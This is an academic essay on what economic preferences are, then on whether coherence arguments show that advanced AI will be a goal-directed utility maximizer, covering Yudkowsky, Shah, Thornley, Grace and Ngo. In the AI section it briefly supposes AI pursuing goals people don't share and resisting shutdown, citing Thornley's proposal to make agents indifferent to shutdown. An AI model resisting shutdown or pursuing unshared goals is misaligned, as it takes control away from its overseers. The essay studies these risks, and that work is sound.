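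The first premise matters more when a theory's rankings go beyond the choices it explains. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2023) uses voting as an example. No individual voter chooses who wins an election, but voters' preferences about who wins explain how they vote. A person's past vote helps predict how she will vote between two new candidates only if it is evidence of what she thinks of the new candidates' policies and personalities. A theory that mentioned only votes would leave out these opinions, which connect her votes in the two elections.

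The first premise also depends on which theory turns out to be best. If people mostly follow rules such as "take the first apartment under $1,000 a month", the best theory of their choices may contain no ranking of apartments. If we say that the $1,000 limit plays the role of a preference because it moves people to act, the premise commits us to very little.

The second premise expresses what philosophers call a naturalistic attitude, the view that we should consult our best scientific theories to find out what exists. Dietrich and List think that someone who accepts the physics of quarks and then asks whether quarks "really" exist is either asking a needless question or doubting the physics. A skeptic can reply with a distinction between truth and empirical adequacy that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made famous. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable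 things is true, even if its other claims are false. An economist could accept utility theory as empirically adequate and suspend judgment on its claims about unobservable things.

Dietrich and List object to choosing among a theory's commitments in this way. But everyone has to discount some features of a model. Economists, for example, don't take the zero and unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function at face value. Dietrich and List can answer that the theory isn't committed to these, because they vary between equally good utility functions. This answer doesn't help with Ruth and Vera, the gamblers who make the same choices for different reasons, because two different theories fit those choices. To decide between the theories, Dietrich and List would look for further evidence, such as what each gambler says about her reasons or how she behaves in other settings. So we can take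 a theory at face value only once we have some reason to prefer it to its rivals, and choices may not provide one.

The best theories in economics are known to be inaccurate, as people's choices between Allais's lotteries show. Dietrich and List reply that models in every science simplify what they describe. That seems right, but if real people have gaps and cycles in their rankings, we should believe only that they have something roughly like the preferences in the model.

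The hardest step is getting from a function in a model to a mental state in an agent, because the function might correspond to something real that is not mental. Dietrich and List reply that this objection misunderstands what mental states are. Beliefs represent the world from the agent's perspective, and preferences motivate her actions. According to functionalism, whatever plays such a role is a mental state. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing such a role is a sign of being a mental state, and they leave aside what preferences feel like.

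This answer gives us a name for a state that plays the role, but it doesn't show that the agent contains one. The booking program, for example, looks up every answer in a table. Utility theory might be the best theory of its bookings, yet no part of the program registers how good Bangkok is. The decision theorist Peter Wakker, whom Dietrich and List cite, calls a model homeomorphic if it matches the process behind the choices as well as the choices themselves, and paramorphic if it matches only the choices. Dietrich and List want economists to aim for homeomorphic models, but a theory that accounts for choices well may still be paramorphic. Their argument therefore establishes at most a presumption in favor of inner states, which evidence about the process could overturn. The word "provisionally" in their conclusion allows for this.

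### Roles, evaluations and judgments

Hausman, another mentalist, argued in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* that economists treat preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank options, whereas a person can want something without comparing it with anything else. They are subjective because they rank options as the person understands them. They are total because they include everything that influences her choice apart from her beliefs and constraints.

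Hausman's usage differs from ordinary speech. Suppose Jill says that she would prefer to stay at home but promised to visit her uncle. In Hausman's sense, if she goes, she prefers going, because her preference already takes the promise into account. Ranking her options by how much she would enjoy them is only a partial evaluation.

Hausman derives his account from what economists assume about preferences. Besides completeness and transitivity, he lists three assumptions that textbooks usually leave unstated: preferences don't depend on what else is available, they stay largely the same over the period in question, and they determine choice together with beliefs. Real people's preferences need not satisfy these assumptions, but preferences must be the kind of thing that could satisfy them. For instance, if a moral commitment could override a person's preferences, those preferences would not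 determine her choice, so they have to include the commitment.

Richard Bradley treats preferences as judgments in a 2017 book. Thoma says that views of this kind identify a preference with an all-things-considered judgment that one option is more desirable or more worth choosing than another. A judgment seems easier to separate from action than a total evaluation is. A smoker might judge that quitting would be better but light a cigarette anyway. The judgment account lets us say that she acts against her preference, but on Hausman's account people who know their options never act against their preferences, so she must prefer to smoke, at least for now.

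In 2018 Erik Angner objected that Hausman's account makes preferences far too intellectual. Hausman had written that people could arrive at complete and transitive rankings only by weighing many competing considerations. Angner took this to commit economists to a theory that preferences form through an exhaustive comparison of everything that matters. He argued that economists have no such theory, that cognitive science counts against it, and that the economists who shaped the postwar theory deliberately left preferences unexplained. In his view, economists don't need Hausman's definition of preference or any other.

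Hausman replies that he never meant to describe a process, and that a total evaluation can be careless or rest on a whim. A complete ranking of everything would be a remarkable intellectual achievement, which he sees as a reason to treat the axioms as idealizations rather than credit people with superhuman powers. He concedes that some of his wording suggested Angner's interpretation. He also thinks some postwar economists, including Samuelson, were wrong about what their own practice required.

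The reply answers Angner's charge, but it also makes Hausman's view less distinctive. He now explains that by calling preferences evaluations he means only that they are rankings that influence choices, which a functionalist could also say. His view is now mostly a claim about the role preferences play: they combine all of a person's motives into one ranking, which, together with her beliefs, influences her choices.

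### The same preferences with different causes

Guala rejects both the mentalist and the behaviorist interpretations. In his view, preferences are belief-dependent dispositions, a description he takes from Hausman. These dispositions are distinct from choices but need not be mental, and many kinds of mechanism can underlie them.

Even in one person, different mental processes can produce the same preference. Suppose Tony once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza. The first time someone offers him another, he feels nauseated and refuses. The second time, he feels fine but remembers what happened and decides against it. The third time, he refuses out of habit, without thinking. Guala says we can correctly attribute the same preference to Tony all three times.

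His main example compares a car buyer with a university hiring committee. The buyer ranks three cars by comfort, speed and price. The committee's three members each rank three candidates.

| The buyer's criterion | Committee member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Member 1 | Car X / Smith | Car Y / Jones | Car Z / Brown |
| Speed | Member 2 | Car Z / Brown | Car X / Smith | Car Y / Jones |
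| Price | Member 3 | Car Y / Jones | Car Z / Brown | Car X / Smith |

To save effort, the buyer compares two cars at a time and takes the one that wins on more criteria, so she prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The committee compares two candidates at a time by majority vote, and prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown, and Brown to Smith. Both have the same cyclical preferences, but the buyer's come from a mental shortcut and the committee's from the university's rules. Showing the buyer the cars differently might help her, but breaking the committee's cycle requires changing the voting procedure.

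Guala concludes that "preference" is an abstract term, like "force" in physics. Economists and biologists apply it to households, mice and hermit crabs. Hermit crabs are more reluctant to leave their shell to escape an electric shock if the shell is a good one. Guala suggests that we need psychology to explain the preferences of humans, sociology for committees and engineering for robots.

A functionalist could accept all of this and say that the committee and the crab have mental states too. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have defended such a view about groups. Guala replies that calling these states mental would be useful only if one science could explain them all, which seems unlikely. He also thinks functionalism misses the point of the dispute in economics. Behavioral economists want their colleagues to study how people's minds produce choices, whereas functionalists traditionally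 hoped to understand the mind without studying its machinery.

This reply is convincing about economics but not about the word "mental". Functionalists think that the common role matters, not the mechanism that plays it. They expect the mechanisms to differ, so they don't expect one science to explain them all. Still, Hausman accepts Guala's criticism enough to restrict his own account to humans. He grants that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of belief-dependent dispositions, but with a different causal basis.

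### Clarke's collapse objection

Guala thinks that functionalism makes mental states too easy to come by. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, makes a related worry precise. His example is Eve, whose utility is 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for hearing a Beyoncé song. She thinks the top card in a deck has a 1/4 chance of being a diamond. If a gamble gives her Beyoncé when the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise, its expected utility is

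1/4 × 80 + 3/4 × 100 = 95.

The reverse gamble has an expected utility of 85. So Eve ranks Aerosmith for certain first, then the gamble worth 95, then the gamble worth 85, and Beyoncé for certain last.

A functionalist takes this model to mean that Eve contains three physical quantities, with the values 100, 80 and 1/4. If they had other values, she would choose whichever option had the highest expected utility according to those values. Eve's circumstances affect the quantities, which in turn determine her choice. For example, spending time with Aerosmith fans might raise the first quantity. The hypothesis does not specify where in her brain the quantities are or what they consist of.

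Clarke argues that the middle step adds almost nothing. Suppose we know only which choice Eve would make in each set of circumstances. In each case her brain is in some overall state that leads to the choice. We can collect all the brain states she would be in when, according to the model, her utility for Aerosmith is 100. Then we define "her utility for Aerosmith is 100" as being in any of those states. We can do the same for every other value and for the other two quantities. Eve now fits the functionalist's description, although we still know only how her choices depend on her circumstances.

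To avoid this result, a functionalist has to deny that such a collection of brain states is a genuine quantity. Most people would accept the difference between solid, liquid and gas as a genuine way for things to vary, but not the difference between "a red solid or a blue liquid" and "a blue solid or a red liquid". But it is hard to find a restriction on genuine quantities that functionalists can accept. If each quantity must be located in one area of the brain, functionalism makes the kind of risky claim about the brain that it was supposed to avoid. Without any restriction, it amounts to a claim about inputs and outputs that behaviorists can accept.

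Clarke favors a milder condition, that a genuine quantity must be possible to change in principle. But he thinks that applying this condition to utility implies that people's choices are implausibly malleable. If a shopper has a utility for each number of apples, and each could take any value, some intervention would make her like 100 apples best, then 2, 3, 0, 1 and finally 99.

Functionalists can answer this part of the objection by limiting the range of values. A thermostat whose dial only goes from 10 to 30 degrees still has a setting. The collapse is a more serious problem, as the two booking programs show. If any collection of states counts, we can define "Bangkok has utility 3/4" to mean that the table's entries fit this number. We can even change this "utility" by rewriting all the relevant entries at once, which has the same effect on bookings as changing the single number in the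 other program. To tell the programs apart, a mentalist has to say something about their internal organization, for instance that one component can change separately from the rest and that many choices would change with it. The component need not be in one place. This claim is risky, as Clarke says, but the risk also makes it informative. This requirement is a problem mainly for economists who wanted to be mentalists without taking any view on how people make decisions.

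### Coffee and tea

Thoma has a different objection, about the content of preferences. Someone drinks coffee on Monday because she prefers its taste to that of tea. On Tuesday she has an important meeting and drinks tea, because she thinks coffee would make her more nervous. In everyday terms, two desires explain her choices, one for the taste of coffee and one to stay calm.

Neither desire is a preference in the economist's sense. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", she reversed her preference overnight. To give her a consistent ranking, we need options such as "coffee on a day without an important meeting" and "tea on a day with one", and we may also have to specify whether she is running late or has left enough for her flatmate. Thoma argues that these fine-grained preferences don't play the role of everyday desires, so a functionalist who defines preferences by that role cannot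 count them as mental states.

Thoma thinks accounts like Hausman's and Bradley's face a different problem, because people rarely seem to form such detailed attitudes. On Monday the coffee drinker just liked the taste of coffee, and didn't have to judge that it was better on days without meetings. A meeting would have triggered her desire to stay calm, but she had no meeting that day, so staying calm never occurred to her. Thoma concludes that we should treat the fine-grained ranking as a summary of what the coffee drinker would choose. The ranking can still help us work out the desires behind her choices, since it shows that meetings make a difference.

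Beck replies that economic theory, rather than everyday psychology, can define the role of preferences, because many functionalists let scientific theories define mental states. The preference is then whatever makes the coffee drinker choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. It doesn't matter if she is unaware of parts of this mechanism, or if some parts are inactive on Monday.

Thoma anticipates this reply and says that it explains nothing. If a person's preference is whatever makes her choose coffee, we may as well leave it out. Beck grants that the preference explains little about a single cup of coffee, but thinks it explains more about many choices taken together. If an economist observes the person only on days without meetings, he might give coffee a higher utility than tea in all circumstances. This would summarize the observed choices perfectly but misdescribe the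 mechanism behind them, because it rules out a mechanism that responds to meetings.

Beck's example works against a behaviorist who cares only about past choices, but not against Thoma, who can say that the economist got the woman's dispositions wrong. Beck's reply also makes functionalism more vulnerable to Clarke's objection. Everyone has some mechanism that produces their choices, so if the whole mechanism counts as the preference, everyone trivially has one.

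Hausman suggests that people's actual choices are no more fine-grained than their desires. A woman may simply drink coffee one day and tea the next. A behaviorist who has watched her for weeks may still be surprised when she chooses tea on a quiet day because she has a sore throat. Mentalists and behaviorists both have to idealize, and both can describe the options in only as much detail as the problem requires.

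This seems right, and it suggests that a mentalist should look for inner states at the level of everyday desires. The woman's taste for coffee and her wish to stay calm are two states, and together they explain her choices on both days and the ranking an economist would construct from those choices. On this view, the fine-grained preference is real only in the sense that real desires produce it. This concedes part of Thoma's point but keeps the mentalist claim that something in the woman causes the pattern in her choices.

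### Explaining and advising

People use decision theory to explain or predict choices, and also to advise on what someone should choose. Okasha (2015) argues that these uses call for different interpretations of utility. He prefers the mentalist one for describing behavior, but thinks we cannot do without the behaviorist one for giving advice.

Suppose Vera can have £60 for certain or a gamble that pays £25 or £100 with equal probability. She values the gamble at £56.25, so she takes the £60. On the behaviorist reading, her utility function is √x because that function represents her choices, and she has maximized expected utility. On a mentalist reading, her utility might be the strength of her desire for money, which is the same for every pound. The gamble then has an expected utility of 62.5, more than the 60 she chose, so she has made a mistake. But her preferences satisfy all the von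 Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so an adviser cannot use the axioms to show her what is wrong. The adviser would need a separate argument that people should maximize the average strength of satisfied desire, and Vera might reasonably answer that she also cares about risk.

The behaviorist reading avoids this problem, but gives an adviser little basis for advice. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, reports the argument that a theory based only on choice has too little normative force because it cannot restrict what people choose in new situations. If the traveler who ranked Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff asks whether Dublin would be a better choice, her earlier choices don't determine the answer, and whichever city she picks will count as the one she prefers. To help her, an adviser has to ask what she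 likes about the other cities.

This is compatible with Okasha's view, since a reading can be necessary for giving advice without being sufficient. The behaviorist reading supports advice about consistency, such as pointing out that two of the traveler's choices between lotteries conflict. But to advise her on which city would suit her, we need to know what she wants.

### What a mentalist is committed to

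If a mentalist wants to say more than a behaviorist who talks about dispositions, she has to make at least three claims about the agent:

- There is an inner state. Something in the agent varies with what she prefers, and it is more than a label for her choices or for her brain as a whole.
- The state has a causal role. Together with the agent's beliefs, it helps produce her choices, so changing it while leaving her beliefs alone would change what she chooses. Researchers can rarely do this to a person, though they can try it on a language model. A mentalist can also give the state a wider role. In Clarke's example, Eve would be disappointed if she gambled on hearing Aerosmith and lost. A wider role makes more evidence relevant, including what Eve says about her feelings, but it also gives the claim more ways to be false.
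- The state is stable across situations. It is at work in many different choices, including choices between new options and choices that someone describes in a new way. Preferences can still change over time, and different circumstances can bring different desires into play, as they do for the coffee drinker. But if we had to assume a new inner state for every question we asked her, we would only be listing her answers.

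## Coherence arguments for utility-maximizing AI

Some researchers think we can predict, before anyone has built advanced AI, how it will make choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that such AI could be catastrophic, argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility theory will throw away things it wants, and that we shouldn't expect a very capable agent to do that.

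The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he describes a chess program that also has to play checkers and must decide how much each game matters. A utility function can record those weights, and Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals this way. Without a utility function, preferences can be circular. In Omohundro's example, which Yudkowsky repeats, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

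People have combined these ideas into a coherence argument:

1. Capable agents avoid sure losses.
2. An agent that avoids sure losses acts as an expected-utility maximizer.
3. An expected-utility maximizer pursues goals in the world.
4. So capable AI will pursue goals in the world.

The conclusion matters because an AI that skillfully pursues a goal people don't share could be dangerous. Neither Omohundro nor Yudkowsky puts the argument in exactly these steps, and both add qualifications. But the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, the argument's best-known critic, recalls that he used to hear people reason this way quite often.

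### A money pump

Suppose a shopping program has the same circular preferences as the shopper with the three drinks. It prefers coffee to tea, tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee, and will pay 1 to swap any of these drinks for the one it prefers. It starts with a pound of coffee and 30 in cash, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Trade | The program gives up | It receives | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
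| 1 | coffee and 1 | cocoa | 29 |
| 2 | cocoa and 1 | tea | 28 |
| 3 | tea and 1 | coffee | 27 |

The program now has its original coffee and 3 less in cash. After ten rounds it has the coffee and no cash. If it had refused every trade, it would still have the coffee and 30 in cash, so decision theorists call its strategy dominated, meaning that another available strategy is certain to do better.

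In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses pumps of this kind to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Such preferences can come from a fairly sensible rule. The book begins with a dean in 1955 who offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 and then, for a $20 bribe, an assistant professorship at $6,000. If there is also an associate professorship at $5,500, a candidate who goes by rank when salaries are within $500 of each other, and by salary otherwise, prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean can then keep charging him bribes to trade one post for another around this cycle.

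But a cyclic agent can escape a simple pump by looking ahead. Suppose the shopping program knows all three offers in advance, and the trader leaves as soon as the program refuses one. The program can work out that if it holds tea, it will pay to get coffee. So at the second offer, it is choosing between keeping its cocoa and ending up with coffee and less cash. It prefers cocoa to coffee, so it refuses. It therefore accepts the first offer, because it can expect to keep the cocoa. It ends up with cocoa and 29, so it avoids a sure loss even though its preferences are still circular. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents who plan, but these need further assumptions about how such agents reason.

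### What counts as a loss

When the program ends up with coffee and 27 instead of coffee and 30, its owner has lost money. Whether the program has lost anything depends on its preferences. For a mentalist, it has lost something if it wants money or things that money could buy.

A behaviorist has more to explain. In Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an agent "locally prefers" one pizza topping to another if it takes the first when offered both. By this definition, the shopping program got what it preferred at every step, since it accepted every trade.

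The behaviorist can answer by offering the program a direct choice between coffee with 30 and coffee with 27. If it takes the 30, its trades led it to an outcome that it would turn down in favor of one it could have had. This defines loss purely in terms of choices. Yudkowsky's argument needs a similar assumption, which he states in a footnote, that the agent prefers more money to less. He adds that the penny can stand for the unrecoverable time spent moving slices of pizza around in a circle.

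However, the behaviorist's test works only if "coffee and 27 after three trades" is the same outcome as "coffee and 27" in the direct choice. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. She ends up where she started, with less money, but this is not a money pump, because she wanted to see Paris. The polite guest example raised the same problem about how to describe options. If an agent can care about the whole sequence of events, then any sequence might be the one it wanted, and no series of trades has to count as a loss.

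### From avoiding losses to maximizing utility

Yudkowsky uses the example of Robert, a hospital administrator, to illustrate the step from avoiding losses to maximizing utility. Robert wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could have saved more lives for less money. If he couldn't save more lives by spending his budget differently, then there is some price per life such that he funds everything that costs less per life and nothing that costs more, apart from complications with large items that he can't buy in part.

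Yudkowsky says that this proves nothing about what Robert is thinking. If Robert accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and never sees one in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. He may even think it wrong to put a price on life, and just rearrange the budget until he can't find a way to save more lives.

To show why agents should also weigh utilities by probabilities, Yudkowsky turns a version of Allais's example into a money pump. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person has a switch that selects either the certain million or the gamble. It is set to the certain million, and a coin toss will decide whether she gets to play. Before the toss, she has a 50 percent chance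 of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble, which gives her a 45 percent chance of $5 million. If the coin lands in her favor, she is choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

Planning helps here too. If she foresees that she would switch back, she can keep the first penny, or she can pay it and stick to her plan. Either way she avoids paying two pennies for nothing, although her preferences still violate the independence axiom.

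Yudkowsky presents these examples as intuitive arguments and says that the real theorems are harder. In his view, a large family of results with different starting points all lead to expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, links expected utility to their axioms and isn't about dominated strategies. Showing that violating the axioms leads to losses requires money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about what the agent foresees.

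Yudkowsky considers Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the result closest to a real proof. Roughly, any rule for acting on observations either matches what someone could do by updating some initial probabilities, or is dominated by a rule that does. The theorem assumes a function that already scores the result of each act, so it can help explain why a system with a fixed way of scoring results should use probabilities, but not why a system should score results at all.

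Thornley finds completeness the hardest axiom to defend by appeal to losses. Suppose a program prefers coffee plus one unit of cash to coffee alone, but has no preference between tea and either of these. It might swap the coffee and cash for tea, and then the tea for coffee alone, losing the cash. Thornley proposes that the program never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, it keeps the tea and avoids the loss, even though it still cannot rank some options.

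A reader's reply to *There are no coherence theorems* defended completeness and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, useful system that lacks it and isn't obviously foolish. One candidate is a program that buys computing services for two business partners and makes a trade only if both approve. Ann prefers contract X and Bob prefers contract Y, so if the program holds either contract, it won't swap it for the other, even at a small discount. The discount would persuade an indifferent agent, so the program's preferences are incomplete. Yet if Ann and Bob each have consistent preferences, nobody can money-pump the program, since it never accepts a trade that either of them dislikes. In 2025 Thornley proposed training AI agents to have no preference between futures in which they run for different lengths of time, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown.

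The philosopher Adam Bales also examined the argument in a 2023 paper, *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, and concluded that it fails, but that the way it fails can teach us how to model advanced AI. One difficulty is that an agent can avoid losses in practice without being immune to them in principle. If the shopping program never meets a trader who deals in all three drinks, its circular preferences may never lose it money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accordingly lists a realistic chance of serious loss as one condition for an agent to reform itself. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, adds that real agents can be only approximately rational. Yudkowsky agrees that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but argues that if an AI is much smarter than we are, we won't be able to spot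 the inconsistencies that remain. This is plausible for simple mistakes like paying to go in circles, but it doesn't address gaps in an agent's preferences, which need not be mistakes.

### Shah's construction

Shah's 2018 objection would apply even if someone solved all these problems. He grants that we can describe a superintelligent AI as maximizing expected utility, but points out that we can describe everything else that way too.

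Call a complete record of what a system observes and does a history, and let its policy be the rule that fixes what it does in each situation. Now define a utility function over histories:

U(h) = 1 if the system does exactly what its policy prescribes throughout history h, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The expected utility of a policy is then the probability that it produces a history with utility 1. For the system's own policy this probability is 1, and no policy can do better. So the system maximizes expected utility, whatever its policy is.

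A robot that only twitches left or right once a second can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences in ten seconds. If its wiring always produces the same sequence, we can assign a utility of 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other 1,023, and the robot's behavior is optimal. If a random number generator drives the twitches, we can give all 1,024 sequences the same utility, and whatever the robot does is optimal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the idea to every object in the universe.

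The shopping program that traded away all its cash is also a perfect maximizer, since we can assign utility 1 to the history in which it does exactly that and 0 to every other. Agents that avoid sure losses therefore act as expected-utility maximizers, but so do agents that don't. If we know only that an AI avoids losses, we can't conclude anything about its utility function that wouldn't also apply to a rock. Economists get the same result if they label every option with the occasion on which a shopper chose it.

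Shah doesn't expect anyone to build a superintelligent robot that only twitches. He argues that this expectation comes from what we know about the people who build AI, and that no theorem about rational choice can replace that knowledge. A system could even contain an excellent model of the world and not use it when it acts, which would be strange but not incoherent.

### Two meanings of "maximizes utility"

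The coherence argument seems valid because the same phrase, "expected-utility maximizer", occurs in two of its premises. In the claim that loss-avoiding agents are expected-utility maximizers, it means that some utility function fits the agent's choices, which is a behaviorist summary. In the claim that expected-utility maximizers pursue goals in the world, it has to mean something more, or the claim would be false of the twitching robot.

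| What "maximizes utility" means | Does avoiding sure losses establish it? | Does it imply pursuing goals in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function over complete histories fits the agent's choices | Yes, but it holds of every agent anyway | No |
| A utility function over a limited class of outcomes, such as amounts of money, fits its choices | Only if we count losses in those outcomes and accept the assumptions behind the money pumps | Yes, in a behavioral sense, if the agent isn't indifferent between those outcomes |
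| An inner state represents certain outcomes and guides its choices toward them | No | Yes, where that state controls what it does |

Yudkowsky mostly uses the behaviorist interpretation, saying that we can view an agent's behavior as consistent with certain relative values. But his agents want something from the start. Robert wants to save lives, and the people who trade apples and oranges want more fruit. Omohundro is closer to mentalism, since he expects an AI to write its preferences into a utility function and use it. He also assumes goals, because he defines an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them. Both arguments are therefore better than the four-step argument, which omits the assumption that the agent has goals and then seems to derive them from intelligence alone.

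### Restricting what utility can depend on

A natural repair is to forbid utility functions like Shah's. The AI researcher Richard Ngo explores this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), with the example of a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If her preferences can concern only states, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment, she has spent $150 to get back to where she was, but if they can concern whole trajectories, she may value the round trip itself.

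Yudkowsky's argument seems to need preferences over states, but Ngo shows that these exclude some reasonable goals. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world can show whether she has succeeded, because records from earlier years could be missing or false. Ngo also points out that no coherence theorem requires preferences to be about states. Strictly speaking, nobody returns to the same state, since the traveler comes home a little older and with new memories. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's overall argument.

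One option between snapshots and complete histories is to let utility depend on anything that happens over time, but treat histories as the same outcome if they differ only in ways that no user, designer or competitor would care about. The robot's 1,024 sequences of twitches then become a single outcome, so no utility function can favor one over the others. The thousand-year book still counts as a goal. We must also rule out agents that are indifferent between everything, as economists do with shoppers.

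With these restrictions, the claim that an AI acts as an expected-utility maximizer leads to real predictions and is still only about behavior. But the restrictions come from our view of which differences matter. An AI could care a great deal about something that seems trivial to us without losing anything by its own standards.

### Preferring simple utility functions

Another fix allows every utility function but treats simpler ones as more likely. Specifying a particular sequence of a million random left and right twitches takes about a million bits, while "have as much money as possible by December" takes a few words. If we expect a short description to fit an AI's choices, we can set aside functions that only record what a random twitcher did.

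The reply that extended Shah's construction to all objects accepts that anything fits some utility function, but argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something as an expected-utility maximizer, its behavior will seem goal-directed to you. This fits the behaviorist view well, since a function that lists a robot's twitches neither summarizes them briefly nor predicts new ones.

Simplicity is not quite enough, though, because some very simple utility functions have little to do with goals in the world. Shah also describes an agent that always takes the option labeled "A". A function that assigns 1 to taking A and 0 to anything else is about as simple as a utility function can be, and it predicts the agent's choices perfectly. But this agent won't plan, gather resources or do anything else that people usually worry about. The coherence theorems also give no reason to expect that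 a simple utility function will fit a capable system. Shah does think that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. But that inference depends on how the system works inside, which its choices alone do not reveal.

### Grace's argument from inner conflict

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, defends a more modest conclusion and relies openly on inner states. She agrees with Shah that coherence doesn't logically exclude any behavior, but replies that it can still make some behavior more likely. She also thinks an agent is coherent only if its choices fit the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer can describe an agent's behavior as coherent when the agent is not.

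Her analogy is two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happily sitting and talking. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other decide. The cars' behavior is the same, but we expect the second couple to settle their dispute and drive off.

Grace's more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership without morning classes, when $5 would have bought one. Some utility function over histories ranks this sequence first. But if the program really contains a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weights them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its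 own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace sees three ways such waste could lead to change: the agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it or select a better one, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. AI Impacts adds that to correct itself, the agent must be able to detect the problem and alter its own preferences. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change them, rather than conclude that losing money must be good because it agreed to every trade.

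Grace suggests that becoming more coherent would make an agent more goal-directed, and not just more consistent about its twitches, because reform usually leaves an agent similar to what it was before. If it has been trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. It won't start wanting to ride a dolphin or to choose balls in one exact sequence. And since it no longer works against itself, it will get more of what it already wanted. She offers these as plausible guesses and doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It can't be overwhelming, since people still make Allais's choices.

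Ngo replies that Grace hasn't explained what the inner preferences are. In a footnote on what counts as one, she mentions a tendency to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That is a fact about behavior, so Ngo thinks Shah's objection still applies. Ngo compares utility to the health points of characters in a computer game, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

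Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that such theorems would be very useful if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said that health points would be a poor guide for someone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolism. He thinks AI researchers make a similar mistake when they use an advanced AI's utilities to reason about how to design it.

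Ngo is right that Grace needs to give an account of inner preferences, though perhaps not a complete one. In Grace's example of the cars, we can point to the two people who disagree. For the assistant program, it would be enough to find one component that tracks the quality of the membership and another that tracks its cost, and to show that changing either one changes many purchases. Such components would be more than a tendency in the program's behavior. Whether a given AI system contains anything like this is an empirical question, and Grace's argument applies only to systems that do.

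Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood his objection. He objected to the step from "it is superintelligent" to "it must care about something", not to an argument that starts from an agent that already cares about fairly simple things. Grace then distinguished between weakly having goals, which means being drawn toward some outcomes at least some of the time, and strongly having goals, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She thinks coherence pressure can move an agent from weakly having goals to strongly having them. Shah agreed that this makes sense, though neither claimed to know how strong the pressure is. They also agreed that the pressure probably has no effect on a system with no goals. Shah wasn't sure that every capable system would have goals, and he questioned whether the language model GPT-3, for instance, cared about things.

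### What training could add

The missing premise may come from the way developers build AI. In reinforcement learning, they score a system's behavior and adjust the system so that it scores higher. In a more recent exchange about Shah's objection, Yudkowsky argued that when the scores depend on later outcomes, training will remove strategies that go around in circles. It should also remove a preference for an arbitrary history, because a system that spends its time producing one exact sequence of twitches will score badly.

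This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The claim that outcomes matter to the system now rests on facts about training, and coherence only explains why the system would trade those outcomes off consistently. Critics of the original argument can accept this, and Shah has long agreed that there are reasons of this sort to expect goal-directed AI.

The revised argument also works on a behaviorist reading:

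1. Developers select AI systems by results of a certain kind, such as the profit a trading program makes.
2. Systems that waste resources get worse results, so selection tends to remove any waste that shows up in training.
3. So the choices of the systems that remain will roughly fit a utility function over results of that kind, at least in situations like those in training.

Suppose a firm gives a hundred trading programs 30 units of money each and keeps the ten that have the most after a year. It probably won't keep a program that pays 3 units each time it trades its way back to what it started with, or one that always takes the option labeled "A". The firm can predict, without looking inside the programs, that the survivors will usually choose a cheaper supplier over a more expensive one, even among suppliers they have never dealt with. A utility function over money summarizes what the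 survivors do, and that summary is enough for the prediction.

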